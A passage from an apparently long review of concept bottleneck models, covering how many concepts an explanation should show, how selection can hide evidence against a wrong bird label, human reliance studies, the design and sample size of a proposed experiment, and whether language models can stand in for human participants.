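In the second round, the wings score 1 − 1 = 0 and the bill scores 0.81 − 0.31 = 0.50, so the result is the same. But averaging can allow duplicates to be chosen in later rounds. Once the belly and the bill are both on the list, the wings score 0.34, even though they still add nothing.

### Six of 28 bird concepts

Barker and colleagues tested their model on the CUB photographs, using the 28 grouped concepts that the dataset's original annotators had worked with. The mask switches all the values of a concept, such as every wing colour, on or off together. Each concept has four attributes on average, so six concepts represent about 24 yes/no attributes.

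They tried the greedy method in both directions, adding concepts to an empty list and removing them from the full one.

| Concepts used | Removing from the full list | Adding to an empty list | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.1% | 46.4% | 26.9% |
| 6 | 75.5% | 62.6% | 55.5% |
| 12 | 75.8% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| 28 | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% |

Six concepts were enough to match the accuracy of all 28, but only when the program chose them by removing concepts from the full list. The paper's text gives 76.1% accuracy for six concepts, a difference within the variation between runs. When the program chose twelve concepts by adding them to a set instead, they did worse than twelve chosen at random.

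The program chooses these six concepts separately for each photograph, after detecting all 28. Chen and colleagues instead put the attributes in one fixed order for every photograph, without grouping them. Their model reached 40.9% accuracy with 8 attributes, 70.3% with 24, 71.8% with 32 and 73.2% with all 112. On another dataset, with 256 concepts, accuracy was 35.4% with the first 32 and 97.9% with the full set.

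The most informative concepts may also be harder to detect. In the same bird model, the detector got 92.4% of values right for the first eight attributes and 96.3% for all 112. If errors are independent, a list of those eight would contain at least one mistake on about 47% of photographs. At the average error rate for all 112 attributes, the figure would be 26%.

### How selection can remove the evidence against a label

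Mutual information is an average over many photographs. For a single photograph, Barker and colleagues instead choose the concepts that minimise the uncertainty in the model's prediction. They prove that the two goals agree if the model's probabilities are accurate. But when the model misidentifies a bird, this rule favours the concepts that leave the least uncertainty in the wrong prediction.

The made-up sparrow weights from earlier show how this could happen. The model misses the striped chest, detects a white throat (+1.0) and a warm-coloured eyebrow (−1.5), and wrongly predicts "Le Conte's" with 62% probability. If the program has to remove one concept, removing the eyebrow would give Savannah 73%, while removing the throat would give Le Conte's 82%. The program removes the throat because that makes the prediction more certain. The reader then sees a confident wrong label without the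 one detected feature that pointed to the right species.

In simulated interventions, where a user corrects the model's concepts, each correction raised accuracy more when the model used fewer concepts. In one example, changing a bird's wings from solid to multi-coloured was enough to correct the label to red-winged blackbird. But the simulated user always knew the true value, and could only correct concepts that the program had kept.

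### Which concepts do people choose?

Barker and colleagues also asked 30 people to look at 30 bird photographs each and tick every concept they considered relevant to identifying the species. The resulting 900 selections form the CUB-Sel dataset.

People varied widely in how many concepts they ticked, and the same person often ticked more for one photograph than for another. For one bird, three people chose five, nine and six concepts, and only "size" was on all three lists. This fits Ahn and Alikhani's finding that people differ in how much they value selective explanations. However, a person who ticks nine relevant concepts may not want to read nine in an explanation.

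The model also did poorly with the concepts people chose. Given six of them, it identified 42.7% of birds, fewer than with six chosen at random. People often picked general features such as shape and bill length, while the program tended to pick more specific ones. People rarely picked "nape colour" or "under-tail colour", and some said they struggled to understand such concepts.

Barker and colleagues call the 42.7% "human accuracy", but the model made those predictions. Participants never had to name a species or judge an AI's answer, so the study did not measure decisions. Participants might have identified birds better with the features they chose than with those the program selected.

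Suppose belly colour and nape colour would each halve the number of possible species if read correctly, so each is worth one bit. A reader who judges a yes/no feature correctly with probability $p$ gets only $1 - H(p)$ bits from it. A reader who is right about the belly 95% of the time and the nape 70% of the time therefore gets 0.71 bits from the belly and 0.12 from the nape. The program scores the two concepts equally, but the belly is worth six times as much to this reader. Bogani and colleagues concluded that concepts help when people can identify them easily, and a selection based only on the model's information doesn't account for how easily people can do so.

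### Does selecting for people improve decisions?

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested selection by human relevance and did measure decisions, but it selected words instead of concepts. An AI judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and highlighted the words behind its answer. In the selective version, the interface greyed out words that a second model predicted people would find irrelevant, such as "this" and "to".

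In the first experiment, 118 participants indicated which words they thought mattered. Selection did not significantly change their accuracy, and they found the task more mentally demanding. Those who chose words freely named 11 on average, mostly positive ones, while those who reviewed the AI's highlights approved 52. This suggests that correcting a machine's list of concepts may be easier for people than writing their own.

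The second experiment used the pooled views of earlier participants. With randomly sampled reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, and the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. Both differences were significant. Half the AI's answers were wrong by design, and with an AI that is right 80% of the time, the same behaviour would raise accuracy less, from about 86% to 90%.

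This is better evidence for selection than any of the accuracy figures for bird models, but people may have benefited from following the highlights rather than from understanding the AI. When the AI was wrong, greying out the irrelevant words raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. People also felt they understood the model better, although the interface had greyed out words the model used. A developer looking for faults would want to see that the model relied on "this" and "to".

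### A different list for each photograph

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) lets the number of concepts vary with the image. The model measures how strongly each concept matches the image, subtracts a learned threshold and sets any negative result to zero. Training penalises every concept that stays above zero.

| Dataset | Concepts available | Average active per image |
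|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 21.0 |
| Birds | 200 | 80.8 |
| Scenes | 1,825 | 51.4 |

The filter lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But 81 active concepts are still too many to show for a bird, so the display shows only those that contribute most to the predicted class. The reader therefore doesn't see active concepts with smaller contributions, or concepts that fell just below the threshold, such as a half-hidden striped chest.

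One of their examples shows how the second cut could hide a mistake. The model labelled an electric ray as a stingray, with scores of 1.65 and 1.97.

| Concept | Contribution to "stingray" | Contribution to "electric ray" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue/green dots | +1.77 | +0.59 |
| Blue dotted ray skin | +1.67 | +0.89 |
| Dotted ray skin | −0.93 | +0.62 |

A list of the top two contributions to "stingray" would contain only evidence for the wrong label. The third concept counts against "stingray" and for the correct answer. Someone could catch the error more easily if the display always included the strongest concept against the label, or showed the two most likely labels side by side.

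Stammer and colleagues' model, which stops adding concepts once it is confident, can also hide mistakes. Readers never see evidence that comes later in its list. They also don't see concepts that the detector missed, because the display leaves out inactive concepts. Stammer and colleagues argue that a small vocabulary has a compensating benefit, because a person can realistically check the names of a few dozen concepts and look for ones that track something irrelevant.

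### Cutting by importance

A designer can also rank the whole vocabulary once and keep only the top concepts. *ReCBM* (2026) describes a model that learns how concepts relate to each other. It ranks a concept highly if the label is sensitive to it and other concepts can't easily replace it. It then searches for a small set that preserves enough of the full model's accuracy on both labels and concepts. The model treats the remaining concepts as unknown and reconstructs them from the ones it kept.

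This works best for typical cases. If birds with yellow bellies nearly always have yellow wings, the model can leave out wing colour and infer it from the belly. It would then get the wing colour wrong for a bird with a yellow belly and grey wings, and the reader would not see the value that needed correcting. The test in *ReCBM* supplied the true values of the selected concepts, so it doesn't show how errors in detecting those concepts would affect the inferred ones.

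### Groups, trees and details on demand

Grouping shortens a list without dropping a topic, but it can hide uncertainty. A display labelled "wing colour: brown" looks the same whether the model scored brown far above grey or only just above it. In their examples, Barker and colleagues show only the values that the model rounds to "yes", so a reader can't see which values fell just short.

A hierarchy spreads the concepts over several steps. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), each branching point of a tree has its own small set of concepts for choosing the next branch. With five concepts at each of three steps, a reader would see 15 in total but only five at a time. The risk is that a mistake at an early step affects the later ones. If the model sends a duck down the songbird branch, the later steps will show only concepts that distinguish one songbird from another. A reader who checks only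 the last step could find every concept plausible and still accept the wrong bird.

A display can also start short and reveal more when the user asks. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied this idea with a program that added up word weights to rate how positive or negative a person's writing was. In their first study, 74 people used one version that showed only an overall meter and another that also coloured each word. Half preferred each version, and their workload ratings did not differ.

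The simple version led some people to overestimate the program. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred it believed it took the context of their writing into account, although both versions used the same word weights. The coloured words revealed mistakes that the meter did not show. For example, one person saw that the program had marked "isolated", the word for their most negative thought, as unimportant.

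Springer and Whittaker ran a second study with 12 students, some of whom had to press a button to see the word colours. They then suggested that users may benefit from simple feedback that hides possible errors at first. Hiding errors at first may help people get used to a system, but it is risky when their job is to catch its mistakes. People tended to examine the details only when something surprised them, so they might never check a label that is wrong but plausible.

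More recent evidence also gives little reason to expect details on demand to reduce cognitive load. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested explanations of an AI system's training data with 32 people. Revealing the information gradually did not effectively reduce cognitive load, although participants felt they learned more. They preferred detailed explanations even though these were more demanding.

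## How could the effect of concept-set size be measured?

To test whether shorter lists improve decisions, researchers would have to show different people the same model's predictions for the same items, with lists of different lengths. The studies by Bogani and colleagues are a good starting point because they include one group without AI help and another that sees only the label. But their model had six concepts, so a new study would need a model with more.

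Suppose the task is to identify birds with a CBM that has 64 concepts. Different groups would see 4, 8, 32 or 64 of them, with either clear or vague names. The no-help and label-only groups bring the total to ten. Eight is worth testing because Canizales and colleagues grade their method by how many of its explanations have eight concepts or fewer. The 64-concept groups are needed to test whether 32 is an upper limit.

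Each longer list should contain all the concepts in the shorter ones. Researchers could then check whether people overlook a striped chest more often when it is one of 64 concepts than when it is one of four.

The simplest way to vary clarity is to keep the model's detectors and change only their names. For example, "striped chest" could become "bold underparts" without changing the weights or the detection errors. Before the experiment, other people could mark which photographs each name applies to. Annotator agreement in the study by Bogani and colleagues (90% for sparrows, 74% for emails) gives rough targets for "clear" and "vague" names.

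Every group should read the same guide to the birds' features, including the groups that see no concepts. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a benefit from the guide for a benefit from the model's concepts. Half of each no-concept group could read the version with vague names.

Researchers should run attention checks before they assign people to groups. In the sparrow study, two-thirds of the people who failed a check were working without AI help. Bogani and colleagues suspect that these people were not used to reading text on the screen and missed the instructions hidden in it.

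### What else changes when a list gets longer?

A longer list usually shows more of what the model used, so people might do better with it even if they find it harder to read. The user study in *Clarity* has a related problem. It compared different models, and those with clearer explanations tended to rely on a few relevant concepts, so the number of concepts and their relevance changed together.

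An experiment could separate the effect of an explanation's length from that of its completeness by using a model trained so that eight concepts determine nearly every label. Showing eight concepts instead of four would then make the explanation more complete, while showing 64 instead of eight would only make it longer. The screen would show which concepts the model detected but not their weights, because people who saw the weights could skip the unimportant concepts. A second experiment could use a model that spreads its weight over all 64 concepts, to represent models that need a long list.

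Longer lists also contain more mistakes. If each concept independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 11% for four concepts to 86% for 64. People might then reject a correct label because they notice a mistake in the list, not because of overload.

To prevent this, researchers could choose photographs where the model makes no errors on concepts five to eight, and correct its errors on the other 56 concepts, which barely affect the label. Every list would then contain the same errors, all among the first four concepts. This takes careful checking by hand because the standard bird dataset labels concepts by species, so a bird photographed from behind can still have the label "striped breast".

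Reading time is harder to control. A deadline would stop some people from finishing the long list, but without one they may get tired or start to rush. The main experiment should probably have no deadline, because the extra time is one of the drawbacks of a long list. All groups should see the same number of photographs, unlike in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues. A bonus for accuracy, such as the £5 that Bogani and colleagues paid to the five most accurate people in each group, gives people a reason not to rush.

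### What should the experiment record?

The main outcome should be team accuracy, reported separately for items the model got right and items it got wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows why the split matters. In one experiment, people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from an AI.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
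|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Showing probabilities barely changed overall accuracy because people who saw them rejected more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score 59% without the probabilities and 53% with them. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is right, so a designer whose model has a different error rate can't use the reported figure directly.

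The model also has to make enough mistakes for the experiment to be informative. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that with a near-perfect AI, people who accept all of its output are almost always right, so every kind of explanation appears to work well.

Researchers should also record how long people take and how demanding they find the task. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes a similar experiment outside concept explanations that varied how many data analyses people saw (one, three or nine), timed the participants, and used a questionnaire that scored intrinsic, extraneous and germane load separately. For concept lists, such a questionnaire could help show whether people struggle with the concepts themselves or with the layout. It should not replace the accuracy measures, since people may not notice what they are missing.

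Trust ratings are easier to collect, but they don't measure reliance. In their review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis describe trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A person may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, without checking its advice. Another may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Even when higher trust leads people to follow the AI more, this helps only on items where the AI is right.

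In the sparrow study, people who edited concepts were more accurate than the label-only group but rated the model lower on one measure of trust, whether it could outperform a human novice (a median of 4 out of 7, compared with 5). Overall trust scores did not differ significantly. Bogani and colleagues note that their questionnaire did not separate trust in the detected concepts from trust in the label, and a user may have good reason to trust one more than the other.

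In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. This lets researchers measure reliance more precisely, in two ways. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the AI's correct one. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the AI is wrong.

However, asking people for their own answers before showing the AI's advice may change the behaviour that researchers want to study. In the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the harm from visible weights disappeared when people gave their own estimates first. The main version of a concept experiment could therefore show the advice immediately and use the no-help group to estimate how hard each photograph is. A separate version could ask for people's own answers first.

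### How many people would it need?

Suppose people are right 80% of the time with one list and 84% with another. The number of independent decisions needed in each group is approximately:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 80% and 84%, this gives:

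$$n = \frac{7.85\times(0.16+0.1344)}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}440$$

Some people are better at the task than others, so ten decisions from one person are less informative than ten from different people. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. With $k$ decisions per person, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of $1+(k-1)\rho$. If each person makes ten decisions and $\rho$ is 0.05, the factor is 1.45. Each group then needs about 2,090 decisions, or 210 people, compared with 144 people if $\rho$ were 0.

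The table gives approximate figures for other differences, assuming the same correlation and a model that gets two of the ten items wrong.

| Difference to detect | Independent decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 86%, all items | 610 | 90 |
| 80% to 84%, all items | 1,440 | 210 |
| 80% to 82%, all items | 6,040 | 880 |
| 55% to 65%, items the model got wrong | 370 | 200 |
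| 55% to 60%, items the model got wrong | 1,530 | 800 |

Bogani and colleagues had about 90 people per group, so on these assumptions they could reliably detect a difference of about six points between two groups. Their chance of detecting a four-point difference was about 45%. They had used simulations to calculate the study size needed to detect a different effect, a small interaction between the type of help, the item's true class and whether the model was right.

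Having each person make more decisions reduces the number of people needed, but with diminishing returns. With 20 decisions each, 141 people per group would be enough, and with 40 decisions, 107. Even with unlimited decisions, each group would need at least 72 people at this correlation. Long sessions would also tire people, especially those with 64 concepts to read.

Ten groups of 210 make 2,100 people, about seven times the average of 309 in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The cost may still be manageable. Bogani and colleagues paid £1.30 per person and excluded 9% of participants in one study and 38% in the other. At those rates, basic pay would be between £3,000 and £4,400 to have 2,100 people left after exclusions, although longer sessions would cost more.

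With so many groups, researchers should choose the main comparison in advance, because testing every pair would require a stricter threshold and therefore more people. Comparing 8 with 32 concepts, with the clear and vague versions combined, would put 420 people on each side and could detect a difference of about three points. Testing whether the number of concepts matters more when their names are vague is harder. Detecting a four-point difference in that effect between clear and vague names would take about 420 people in each of the groups involved.

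A non-significant result would also need careful reading. Dinu and colleagues found no significant effect of explanation length, but their estimate was compatible with a large one. To show that length has little effect, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then show that the plausible range of effects excludes anything larger.

Adding participants also can't make up for having too few items. The sparrow study used 20 photographs, and the model had misclassified only four of them. Some photographs may be much harder than others to judge with a long list, so even a precise result for those four may not apply to new ones. The model misclassified only 11 of its 59 test photographs, so a study that included many more misclassified photographs would need a larger test set.

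### Could language models stand in for people?

Researchers could replace the participants with language models, which cost much less. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested concept explanations of text classifiers this way in 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. The language model reads which concepts matter for each class, studies 20 example texts labeled with the classifier's outputs, and then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. Half the texts are ones the classifier got wrong.

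This is forward simulation, so a high score doesn't show that the explanations would help anyone notice the classifier's mistakes. The simulated users also ignored the explanations at times. When the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no measurable difference, probably because the language model could classify the texts without them. They helped only when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0".

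Poché and colleagues tried vocabularies of 3 to 500 concepts and report that the best number was often very high. However, they showed only concepts that made up more than 5% of the total importance, so the explanation of any single text had fewer than 20 concepts, even when 500 were available. Their result is therefore not evidence that long lists are easy to use.

They acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order. As evidence that language models resemble human participants, they rely on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which repeated one user study with seven language models. The user study compared two kinds of written explanation in tasks such as judging whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The best models matched six of the nine statistical results. They did well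 on predicting an app's output and badly on confidence. The study did not vary explanation length.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) is a newer and broader check, which compared 14 models with the results of five human studies. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as people and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.65 overall and 0.67 for reliance on AI. But the reliance test ranked only three conditions, and a random order of three scores 0.5 or higher half the time. Newer models were not always more like people. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, scored 0.63 overall, and the much newer Claude 4.8 Opus scored 0.61.

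Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, found larger problems when they compared open models with people who had to accept an AI's answer or look it up. The best model in their balanced test missed people's reliance rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as law and mathematics, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference would have been off by only 4.6.

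Simulated users don't need to match people exactly to rank two displays correctly. Kenny and colleagues show that the order is safe if:

$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j| < |\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are people's average scores with the two displays, and $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ are the amounts by which the simulated scores differ from them. If a language model scores six points too high with both displays, the errors cancel out. But if people score 84% with eight concepts and 80% with 32, while the language model scores 90% and 91%, its errors are 6 and 11 points. These errors differ by five points, which is more than the four-point difference between people's scores, so the model's scores favor the wrong display.

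Errors of this kind seem likely for list length. A language model has the whole list in its input and doesn't get bored or earn more per hour by skimming. It has also read about many concepts that people may find unfamiliar, such as the blue-whitish veil. Language models can have trouble with long inputs too, but there is no reason to expect the trouble to start at the same length as it does for people. The experiment varies both length and clarity, and a language model may differ greatly from a human reader on both.

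That difference could still be useful in a pilot. If a language model identifies the birds no better from 64 concepts than from eight, the extra concepts may contain little useful information. If the model does much better with 64 and people don't, the extra concepts are probably informative but people are failing to use them.
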